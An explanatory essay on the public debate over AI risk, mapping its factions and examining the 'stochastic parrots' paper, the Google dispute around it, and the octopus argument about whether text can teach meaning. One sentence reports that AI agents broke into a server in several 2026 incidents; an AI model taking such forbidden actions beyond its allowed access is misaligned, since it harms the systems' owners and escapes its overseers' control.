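# The public debate over AI risk: "stochastic parrots", "doomers", "deniers" and the sociology of the disagreement

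## The camps in the argument over AI risk

Researchers, companies, campaigners, journalists and politicians disagree about what harm artificial intelligence may do, how soon, and who should prevent it. Some of the ideas in this debate go back decades, but it reached a mass audience only after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The participants also argue about one another, often using a few common labels. Critics of the technology call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that join words by probability without reference to meaning. Opponents call people who expect a catastrophe "doomers" and people who dismiss the danger "deniers".

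### How a language model becomes an agent

Most of the dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a web of simple calculating units. Its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between units. These strengths are numbers called weights, and nobody sets them by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes the stages in which developers arrive at them.

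Developers first collect text, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and some harmful material. During pretraining, the network receives a stretch of this text, such as "The capital of Australia is", and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If the original continues with "Canberra" and the network rated that unlikely, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to improve similar predictions. This is repeated over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which only continues text. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data.

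Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. The scores sometimes reflect human preferences, but in mathematics and programming they can come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026, gains in ability came increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone.

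The model itself only outputs text. Ordinary software around it, called scaffolding, turns it into an agent. The model writes a command, for instance to open a web page or run a program. The scaffolding carries out the command and returns the result as text, and the model then writes the next command. This loop continues until the task is done or something stops it. An agent with a memory, a browser and access to a computer can pursue, with little supervision, a goal that a user typed in one sentence.

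People in the debate often have different stages of an AI system in mind, so two claims that seem to conflict can both be true of the same system. Someone who says "it only predicts the next word" is describing the task set in pretraining, while someone who says "it broke into a server", as agents did in several incidents in 2026, is describing a model with tools.

### The vocabulary

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a paper on how the media talk about AI, distinguishes this from catastrophic risk, which covers harm to very many people, often caused by someone misusing a powerful system to make weapons or commit serious cybercrime.

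Two research communities study what can go wrong with AI. AI safety concentrates on systems capable enough to compete with humanity for control, while AI ethics concentrates on harms from present technology, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, lost privacy, copyright, and energy use. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who admits to leaning towards the safety side, says the two differ mostly in emphasis. But he also describes hostility between them, quoting Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022. Only months earlier, Aaronson had thought the two names were near synonyms, but he then learned that the communities "despise each other".

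Accelerationism is the view that developers should build AI as fast as possible and that most safety restrictions do harm. Accelerationists fear above all that regulation will delay or prevent AI's benefits.

The wry shorthand p(doom) means a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues reproduce some well-known figures in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*: above 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky; 50% for Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback; 10 to 25% for Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic; and 0% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun. These figures are less precise than they appear. Amodei's includes deliberate misuse by people. Dan Hendrycks, who drafted a Californian AI safety bill, raised his estimate from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023. Morris notes that Geoffrey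 Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, has said 10%, 20% and 50% at different times.

### Five positions

Yudkowsky and Hinton are the people most often associated with the view that catastrophe is likely, or at least likely enough to determine policy. As Häggström sets out the reasoning, it is possible to build a machine far better than people at the skills needed to take over the world, and developers may do so fairly soon. Unless they succeed in giving it goals that match human values, it may acquire other goals and put them before human welfare. Anyone who accepts all this has reason to worry about companies that keep building more capable systems without knowing how to give them goals that match human values.

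The camp is far from united. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, describes a long feud over Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. To many around Yudkowsky it is a hypocrite, building the thing it warns about. Others see a cautious company that can do safety research on the most advanced models, shame its rivals into better practice and raise the alarm if things go wrong. (Justen works for a journalism centre whose funder, Coefficient Giving, is itself a major backer of AI safety work.)

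Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company dismissed her in 2020, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argue that AI is already causing harm. Their field took shape in the mid-2010s, and Justen traces some of its energy to 2016 research that found racial bias in facial recognition and in tools for prison sentencing. This camp argues that attention and regulation should go first to such harms, because it is possible to name the victims and hold companies to account. Its older complaints are bias and the exploitation of data workers, and it has more recently added water and energy use, copyright violations and the effect of AI on critical thinking.

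Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton hold that AI is a powerful but ordinary technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Their argument rests on bottlenecks that slow AI's effects. In drug discovery, an example that Morris uses, AI may find candidate medicines quickly, but patient trials and official approval still take years.

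Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. They call advanced AI transformative, expect human and organisational change to limit its pace more than model abilities do, and want society to put far more effort into resilience. Narayanan (2026) limits this view in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying the framework holds unless and until a discontinuity arrives, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones.

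The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the best-known accelerationist. A more exotic version of accelerationism, called "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, spread from late 2022 through a then-anonymous account on X, whose owner presented the growth of intelligence as something like the will of the universe. Most accelerationists don't rely on that idea. According to Justen, they argue that delay means more deaths and fewer discoveries, that large companies will use safety rules to shut out small ones, and that governments will use the rules to gather power.

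Another camp thinks the technology is largely a fraud. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna called their 2025 book *The AI Con*. A column in the newsletter Slow Boring suggests that sceptics, some of whom expect an "AI bubble" to burst, far outnumber true accelerationists among the doomers' opponents, but this is an impression with no survey behind it. The charge of fraud also combines two separate claims, that the machines do not work and that investors will lose their money. A company can lose a fortune on a product that works. The claim that the machines do not work has become hard to defend without qualification. Bengio and colleagues record that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, though they also list fabricated statements among the persistent faults.

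### Why two camps are too few

Journalists often describe the debate as having two sides. When OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* divided the debate between doomers and accelerationists.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, belongs to neither camp. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) describes a December 2025 event where he said that LLMs lack models of the world, that nobody can really align them (make them reliably do what people intend), and that they hallucinate, or make things up, even when told not to. Despite his low opinion of the technology, Marcus (2026) called for a public boycott in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, saying that the leading companies were doing something "irreversible and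 incredibly dangerous". Later the same month, PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) reported his case for outside regulation. In October he warned that people would die, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

Marcus's low opinion of AI systems adds to his fear of them, since a system that does not understand an instruction cannot be trusted to obey it. He does not worry much about extinction, though, because he thinks humans are too widely spread, varied and resilient.

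Morris sorts public talk about AI by whether the speaker thinks AI is good or bad, how well they think it works, and how fast they expect it to advance and spread. Speakers in the hype and doom categories agree that AI is powerful and moving fast, but disagree about whether that is good. For people who think AI works poorly, the only categories are "denial" and "normalcy", and neither fits someone who calls for a boycott because they consider AI dangerous.

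The alliances also depend on the question. In a June 2023 public debate on whether AI threatens human existence, LeCun, an accelerationist, and Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts among the ethicists, argued against two advocates of AI safety. On whether companies need restraining, the ethics and safety camps side against the accelerationists, the alliance Häggström would like to see. The philosopher Émile Torres groups safety with acceleration because both communities grew out of the same futurist movements and, Torres argues, both ultimately want superintelligence.

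### The map of 2023 and what has happened to it

In autumn 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made an early attempt to describe the debate as having more than two sides. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, published on Schneier on Security, divided the field into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The doomsayers, including Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, talk about extinction. The reformers, such as Buolamwini and the writer Cathy O'Neil, talk about policing that falls hardest on people of colour, hiring systems that mark down women's résumés, and contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for low pay. The warriors, such as the former Google head Eric Schmidt, talk about terrorists and losing a race with China, and some of them stand to make money from the alarm. Schneier and Sanders advised readers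 to listen for vocabulary, since one group says "safety" where others say "ethics" or "security". They endorsed the reformers' complaints and thought the doomsayers were making a misguided bet.

The warriors have become the least useful category, because wanting to beat China no longer sets them apart. Justen points out that nearly everyone in Washington shares that goal and that they draw opposite policies from it. Safety advocates would deny China advanced chips, while the pro-industry "Tech Right" around President Trump would sell them freely so that other countries come to depend on American technology. A narrower belief, which Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, does still distinguish a faction. This is the belief that whoever first builds superintelligence could easily disarm every rival. Its holders agree with the doomsayers about how powerful such a system would be,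 but disagree with them about whether its owners could keep control of it.

The doomsayers no longer fit their description either. Schneier and Sanders portrayed them as focused on the distant future, but by 2024 Häggström wanted to drop the distinction between near-term and long-term risk, because many experts expected the decisive advances within years. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) recounts how the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The safety coalition has also taken up job loss, child safety and the concentration of power, some of which used to be the reformers' concerns.

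The 2023 map had no separate category for accelerationists and placed a call to speed up under the warriors. *The Stories We Govern By*, a later academic survey by Oldenburg and Papyshev, divides the debate into three camps: existential-risk proponents, critical scholars of AI, and accelerationists. Narayanan and Kapoor still have no obvious place among them.

Party politics has further complicated these divisions. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* finds three camps on the American right alone, among them religious and populist sceptics who fear for workers, families and local communities. In July 2025 the populist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren all opposed a plan to penalise states that regulate AI. In September 2026 *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) gave radio audiences a guide to the people in the debate's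 many factions, including Gebru, Amodei, Bannon and Hinton.

### Turning points, 2020 to 2026

- December 2020: Timnit Gebru's employment at Google ends in a dispute over a paper on language models.
- March 2021: The "stochastic parrots" paper appears.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: An open letter asks AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months.
- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
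- November 2023: Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.
- July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 against the plan to penalise states that regulate AI.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic; technology executives meet President Trump on the 29th.

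## The 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper and its phrase

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a fourteen-page conference paper on the risks of building ever larger language models and on how big is too big. The parrot comparison takes up about a page. Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru had recently left Google. The fourth author, listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", was Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's AI ethics team with Gebru and still worked at Google when the final version came out in January 2021. The four warned about pollution, prejudice, wasted research, and readers who mistake generated text for something a person meant, but did not discuss superintelligence or extinction.

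### Energy, data and test scores

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discusses energy use first, relying on estimates by Emma Strubell and colleagues. They calculated that one training procedure released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. That procedure was far from a normal training run because it included an automated search through many network designs, and Google engineers later calculated that the estimate was 88 times too high for the search as Google had run it. A single training run of BERT, a widely used Google model, took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. The paper also notes that running a popular model might use more energy than training it.

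*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* mainly objected that the environmental harms of large language models fall on people who don't benefit from them. Residents of the Maldives may lose their islands to rising seas, but nobody was building large models for Dhivehi, the language they speak. Gebru has continued to make the argument about energy. In the podcast episode *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said that AI data centres aren't really necessary.

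"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that a huge collection of web text is not necessarily varied. OpenAI had gathered the text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. It then filtered the text for GPT-3, the next model, to resemble that collection. The makers of another large collection threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual. This removed pornography and some hate speech, but also pages that gay and transgender people had written for one another. The paper used the term "documentation debt" for what developers face when their data are undocumented and already too large to document. It recommended setting a budget for documentation and collecting only as much text as that budget covers.

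They also thought that researchers were chasing the wrong goal. BERT had set records on benchmarks, standard tests meant to measure language understanding and common sense, and about a quarter of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited it. They argued that "no actual language understanding is taking place". First, other researchers had removed accidental clues from some tests and found that models were relying on them. Second, languages pair form with meaning, while the training data contain only form. Bender and Alexander Koller had made the second argument in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus, which Weil retold in a 2023 profile of Bender for New York magazine.

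The experiments showed only that particular models took shortcuts on particular tests. The broader claim that no language model understands anything depends almost entirely on the theory.

### The defining sentence

The parrot passage begins with a sample of GPT-3's writing. Two researchers had prompted the model with a question about a Russian mercenary group, and it produced fluent questions and answers that gave the group's leader a detailed career, including a seat in parliament he never held. Bender and her co-authors called such text only "seemingly coherent". They argued that people understand one another by guessing at intentions and shared knowledge, and that readers make the same guesses about a machine's text even though it expresses no one's intention.

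"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on the probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

Linguistic forms are the observable side of language, such as letters, words and their order. "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution. The word answers the common objection that models write sentences nobody has written before. In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview from October 2024, Bender takes it to mean that the system parrots things back, "but not verbatim". "Haphazardly" is harder to defend. A program that follows patterns drawn from hundreds of gigabytes of text is not haphazard in the usual sense, and the authors probably meant that no purpose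 directs its choices.

Most of the later argument is about the phrase "without any reference to meaning". A few lines earlier, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" states that generated text has no intention to communicate behind it and is not based on any "model of the world" or any model of what the reader is thinking. The paper says it could not have been, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener".

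Salvaggio (2026), an artist and critic of AI who is sympathetic to the authors, went through this passage line by line. He saw an easy rebuttal to the last point, since much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners. He answers that the text preserves the surface of those exchanges but loses the intent behind them, and compares this to a dog that can go to church but cannot be Catholic. He found the denial of any model of the reader hardest to accept, because companies now use human ratings to tune their systems to an imagined reader. The denial of a model of the world differs in that researchers can look inside a network for something that tracks the state of the world, and could in principle find it.

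The systems the paper covers are listed in a table, from BERT, with 340 million weights and 16 gigabytes of text, through GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, to Google's Switch-C, with 1.57 trillion. None of them was a chatbot trained on human ratings, and none could search the web or run programs. Some, like BERT, did not ordinarily write text at all. In the 2024 interview Bender said that she and her colleagues had felt they were "on thin ice" with the parrot passage, because in late 2020 most people used language models as parts of larger systems. A speech recogniser, for example, would produce several possible transcriptions and a language model would pick the most likely one, so the information came from the person speaking. The passage was a warning about what would happen if people began publishing a model's own text, and within two years OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

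### Harms and recommendations

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" predicted that models would repeat the prejudices in their data, and that the resulting text would end up in the training data of later models. It also said extremists could use models to fill a message board with invented comrades, so that a recruit would feel less alone. In its most concrete example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" in Arabic as "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent enough that nobody reading it had reason to suspect a mistake.

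"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" urged researchers to report energy use, document data, and consult the people a system might hurt before building it. It did not call for a ban. It recommended "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes. It conceded that larger models might improve automatic captions for deaf people, and suggested looking for other ways to get the same benefit, or marking generated text so that software could detect it. It was firmest about machines that imitate people, which it called "a bright line in ethical AI development".

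### The dispute at Google

Google requires its researchers to get approval before they publish. In November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google staff off it. Gebru replied with conditions, including that the company tell her who had objected and why, and said that if they were not met she would agree a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women in the research division, criticising the company's record on diversity. On 2 December Google ended her employment.

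Gebru says Google fired her. Google said that she had offered to resign, and that it had accepted with immediate effect because of an email she had sent. Jeff Dean, then head of the company's AI research, told staff that the paper had been submitted for internal review only a day before the conference deadline. He also said it ignored recent work on making large models more efficient and less biased.

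The published version does cite work on both subjects, but Dean's reviewers saw an earlier draft. The computational linguist Yoav Goldberg, who had also read an earlier draft, called the final text "much improved in many ways" in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). So Dean may have had a point about the draft. But missing references are usually a reason to revise a paper, and they don't seem to justify requiring the authors to withdraw it.

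In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her work account, and on 19 February it dismissed her. The company said that she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside its systems. Mitchell had been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Her dismissal grew out of the fight over Gebru's, so the common account that Google fired two researchers over the paper is too simple in her case. Three other contributors, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, all of Google, are not listed as authors, but Bender's lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), credit them with joint work.

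The dispute made the paper famous before outsiders could easily read it. Bender's *Stochastic Parrots* page at the University of Washington, which collects press coverage, lists articles dated 3 and 4 December 2020, three months before the conference. Bender told Tech Brew (2021) that the paper got so much attention "because Google connected it to firing Dr. Gebru", and that people who read it wondered why anyone would lose a job over it.

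### Goldberg's criticism

Goldberg published his criticism on 23 January 2021. He endorsed most of the paper and told people to read it, but made two objections.

Goldberg objected, among other things, that the title is about size while "not a single criticism or concern in the paper is actually about model size". A small model can also waste energy, learn from bad data and parrot what it learned. Switch-C, the largest model in the paper's table, was more efficient than some smaller ones. Goldberg feared that journalists and regulators would focus on size and conclude that small models were safe.

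He was right about energy, which depends on how much computation a model needs, not just how many weights it has. He was also right about the parrot, since the paper's definition covers any system trained to predict text, including the far simpler ones of the 1980s. But "not a single" goes too far. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites evidence that larger models are more likely than smaller ones to reveal personal information from their training data. It also argues that the main danger comes from text fluent enough to fool readers, and only the larger models could stay on topic for paragraphs.

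Gebru replied that "size" included the size of the training data, and the paper's opening lines support her. Goldberg then added that the paper never explains why a large amount of data would be bad in itself. It does explain this, arguing that past a certain size nobody can document the data, so nobody can be held accountable for what is in them. Goldberg could still answer that a rich enough company might document a very large collection, and I see nothing in the paper that contradicts this.

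His other objection was political. He wrote that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" assumes a model should reflect the world as its authors think it should be, and never mentions the alternative of a model that reflects language as people use it. A model trained without slurs cannot recognise abuse, and historians and novelists need models that reflect how unpleasant people talk.

Readers answered Goldberg in the comments below the piece. One pointed out that the passages on harm are conditional, describing what follows if a model produces abusive text and someone publishes it. Another objection was that web text is a poor sample of how people use language, so a model trained on it would not meet Goldberg's own standard. The example of slurs also fails, because the authors themselves criticise crude word filters, partly for removing text in which people reclaim slurs. Goldberg's criticism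 of the tone is stronger. The authors write that any algorithmic definition of offensive language is "necessarily political", but they present their own politics as the starting point without arguing for it.

### How the phrase spread

The philosopher Regina Rini had already written of a "statistical parrot" and the computer scientist Stuart Russell of "randomized parrots", but the 2021 version caught on, and ChatGPT brought it to a mass audience. In December 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The American Dialect Society made "stochastic parrot" its AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT".

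By then many people were using the phrase for AI in general. The Wall Street Journal called it "A Name for AI That Sounds a Bit Less Intelligent" in a January 2024 headline. Even interviews with Bender used it in this broader sense. Her *Media*, a list of press appearances, includes a July 2025 Swiss radio item whose French title has her saying that AI is a stochastic parrot with no capacity for reasoning.

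The phrase also became an insult. Bender told Costello and colleagues that people strongly attached to AI heard it as an attack on something they identified with, and then turned it on other people. She considers it "just a description" of a language model but dehumanising when applied to a person. She read Altman's tweet as an attempt to make humans look smaller so that he could make bigger claims for his product. That may read too much into a short joke, but the tweet does pose a serious challenge to explain what people do with language that a stochastic parrot does not. Bender answers that people always experience form and meaning together.

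Her one regret about the wording is that the noun and the emoji in the title made readers think of the bird, when real parrots "undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind". The phrase was meant to evoke the verb "to parrot", to repeat without understanding. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay by an admirer of the paper, keeps the comparison to the bird on the grounds that parrots mimic human speech superbly and plainly do not understand words as people do.

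### The authors and their allies in 2026

Mitchell and Bender, two of the paper's authors, wrote about the phrase again in 2026. Mitchell published a post titled *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot* in March. Bender published *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* in May and gave an interview to IEEE Spectrum in June. Bender says that the phrase describes a kind of system and is not a hypothesis about it, and that it was never about "AI".

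"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" supports Bender on the phrase's scope. It defines a language model as a system trained to predict pieces of text, and its claim is about the text such a system generates. Bender also rejects the wider use because, as she argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), "AI" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, so the phrase can't be true or false of AI in general. But she doesn't limit the phrase to the models of 2020. In the 2024 interview she called the AI summaries in Google's search results "a stochastic parrot thing", and those summaries come from a model with further training and a search engine attached.

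The metaphor also does not fit well with Bender's more recent advice. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing software by what people build it to do and avoiding grand metaphors about cognition. The parrot metaphor is at least modest, but a parrot is still an animal with a mind. Bender's other name for chatbots, "synthetic text extruding machines", fits the advice better but is much less memorable.

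Eryk Salvaggio, who had defended the phrase for years, stopped using it for agents. He had tried to extend it to "stochastic flocks", meaning systems in which many copies of a model direct and check one another. *On Flocks*, a post in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, gives his reasons. When he defended the phrase to a room of agent designers in San Francisco, he found that many people stop listening once they hear it. Mitchell's post made him doubt that a flock was the right extension. Bender had also criticised his wish to reclaim the term "AI", which left him unsure that he was the right person to speak for her work.

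Bender replied on the social network Bluesky that the metaphor's status as such a shibboleth was "not unrelated to misogyny". Salvaggio agreed. She then asked him to consider the privilege that let him walk away from abuse aimed at her. When she read his essay on flocks, she objected to its opening, "AI technology is advancing", and asked which systems he meant and how he was measuring their progress. He had meant language models that write code, and thought the questions were traps. The two agree on nearly everything, and Salvaggio has only a small quibble with the 2021 definition. He notes that scholars in some fields, including media studies, define "meaning" in ways that would let a model's text refer to meaning.

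### If no evidence can refute it

Descriptions can be wrong, so calling the phrase a description does not by itself protect it from evidence. Whether any evidence could count against it depends on what "meaning" requires. A footnote in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" suggests distinguishing communicative intent from mere control over a model's style or topic by asking whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. On that reading no test result matters, because a model could answer every question correctly and there might still be nobody accountable for the answers.

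The warning about accountability still applies after every improvement in the models, including the olympiad medals of 2025. This fits Salvaggio's argument that serious criticism never depended on the technology being useless. The critics' complaints about labour, waste and responsibility also apply to a program that works, perhaps more strongly, because more people will use it.

A definition of "stochastic parrot" based on accountability can fit both a model that fails a task and one that succeeds. It therefore gives no reason to expect failure and cannot settle what models can do. Yet people often use the phrase to argue that models cannot reason or will soon stop improving. Salvaggio quotes the writer Dan Kagan-Kans, who complained in 2025 that because of this idea much of the intellectual left regards fundamental questions about AI's capabilities as "settled".

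"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" sometimes treated its view as open to evidence. It said that altered tests showed that language models lacked understanding, and it denied that generated text rests on any model of the world. If failures on altered tests counted for this view in 2021, successes on well-designed tests have to count against it now. The researcher David Manheim has separated seven claims that people make with the phrase, and some of them can be tested by experiment even if Bender's own version cannot.

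## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

The phrase "stochastic parrots" draws on an argument that Bender had made a year earlier with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany. If the argument is right, no amount of additional text could teach a language model what its words mean. The dispute began with a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018, as Julian Michael recounts in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). Bender and Koller's paper won a thematic prize at a leading computational linguistics conference.

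### The premises

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, were answering colleagues who had written that models such as BERT "understand" or "comprehend" language. (NLU is natural-language understanding.) Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A language model learns from form alone.
3. No learner can work out such a relation from only one side of it.
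4. Therefore a language model does not learn meaning.

Form, as in the parrots paper, is the observable side of language. "Climbing towards NLU" uses a working definition of meaning as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. A listener does this partly through conventional meaning, which stays the same wherever people use the expression, and partly by guessing what the speaker has in mind. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to guess that this means putting a hand inside the coat.

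The intent can be about a physical object, a bank account or an imaginary world, as long as it is about something other than language.

Bender and Koller define "language model" just as strictly, as a system trained only to predict strings. They explicitly exclude from their argument any system trained further on, for example, reading tests with answers. That exemption was a side remark in 2020, but it now covers almost every chatbot. They also accept that models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning from text.

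### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands. They find telegraphs left by earlier visitors and connected by an underwater cable, and they start sending each other messages. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A types. It also notices which words turn up in similar places. But it has never seen the things the islanders talk about, so it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

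O grows lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" stands for, but B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, because she assumes that whoever wrote the words meant something by them. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O has nothing useful to say, and A would discover the deception if she lived long enough.

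The story supports the premise that nobody can learn the relation from one side. O has ample intelligence and time, and lacks only access to the islands. Bender and Koller add two plainer cases. In one, a model reads all the Java code on the website GitHub, without any program's inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model gets English text and photographs with nothing to connect them, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call both tests ridiculous, and their point is that the tests are unfair only because the training data left something out. They add that children do not learn language from form alone either, citing Dutch children who chose to watch German television and did not pick up German from it.

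In the octopus story, Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus's answers will eventually go wrong. When they tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" In John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rule books. Searle assumed that the answers would be perfect but denied that there was any understanding behind them.

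This prediction has not held up well. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that the models of the day often gave plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults, and they retold the story so that A might never notice the switch. Those models were trained on much more text than two castaways' messages, but Bender and Koller had written that the amount of text was irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and a learner without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. So if a model can handle new requests, either its training included more than form or form carries more information than Bender and Koller thought.

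### Does meaning have to reach outside language?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition of meaning behind this argument. Many words mean something without picking out any object, including "justice", "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion". Even the meaning of "postage stamp" is hard to explain by reference. People would still recognise a stamp if it were made of glass, were larger than a house or existed only online, so nobody can have learned the word by surveying the things it applies to. Roughly, something is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies mostly in its connections to "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and text is full of such connections.

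Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller assume reference, the link between a word and a thing, is the key to meaning. This is slightly inaccurate, because Bender and Koller's definition links words to intentions, and they allow for intentions about abstract things. But they chose their definition without proving it, so a conceptual role theorist can reject it.

A better reply is that connections between words don't determine which network of concepts fits the actual world. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that indefinitely many such networks are internally coherent. If someone swapped "left" and "right" throughout an encyclopedia, it would remain consistent while describing a mirror image of the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes a similar point about theories that locate meaning in the inferences a word permits, which also need some contact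 with the world, such as a person pointing and saying "this is a cat".

Piantadosi and Hill can accept most of this, because they regard reference as one part of a word's role, important for some words and not for others. The octopus does not know what coconuts look like, but people once did not know what water is made of, and "water" still meant something to them. On this view, a text-only model lacks much of the meaning of "coconut" but may lack nothing for "and" or "therefore", as Coelho Mollo and Millière also think plausible.

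Christopher Manning, a Stanford computer scientist who debated Bender at a conference in 2022, goes further by proposing that a word's meaning is simply a description of the contexts in which it appears. This would make the premise false by definition. When Weil asked him to define meaning itself, he said this was difficult.

### Do models learn only from form?

The premise is close to true of a model that has only been pretrained on text, but it is false of a chatbot, which developers then train on people's judgements of its answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their case for grounding on this later training.

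They borrow two conditions from philosophers who study how a brain state can be about something. First, the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, selection or learning must have given the state the function of carrying that information, because only something with such a function can misrepresent. Smoke has no such function, so it cannot misrepresent fire, but a nerve cell whose function is to detect edges misrepresents when it fires and there is no edge.

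Text meets the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote it live in the world and describe it. Most people's connection to enriched uranium is also indirect, since they know of it only from what others have told them. The second condition is harder to meet, because next-word predictions are scored only against text. Human feedback changes that, because raters judge answers partly by whether they are true. The truth of a factual answer depends on the world, so the model's internal states acquire the function of tracking the world.

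Cojocariu (2026), a master's student in Bucharest, objects in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that this borrows the raters' connection to the world. The theory became credible by explaining animals. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, whereas a model that makes a false statement is penalized only if a rater notices. This is a real weakness where raters are ignorant or easily charmed. It matters less for mathematics and programming, where an automatic check can score the answer. A model that learns from whether its programs pass their tests gets some information about what code does when it runs, which Bender and Koller left out of their Java example.

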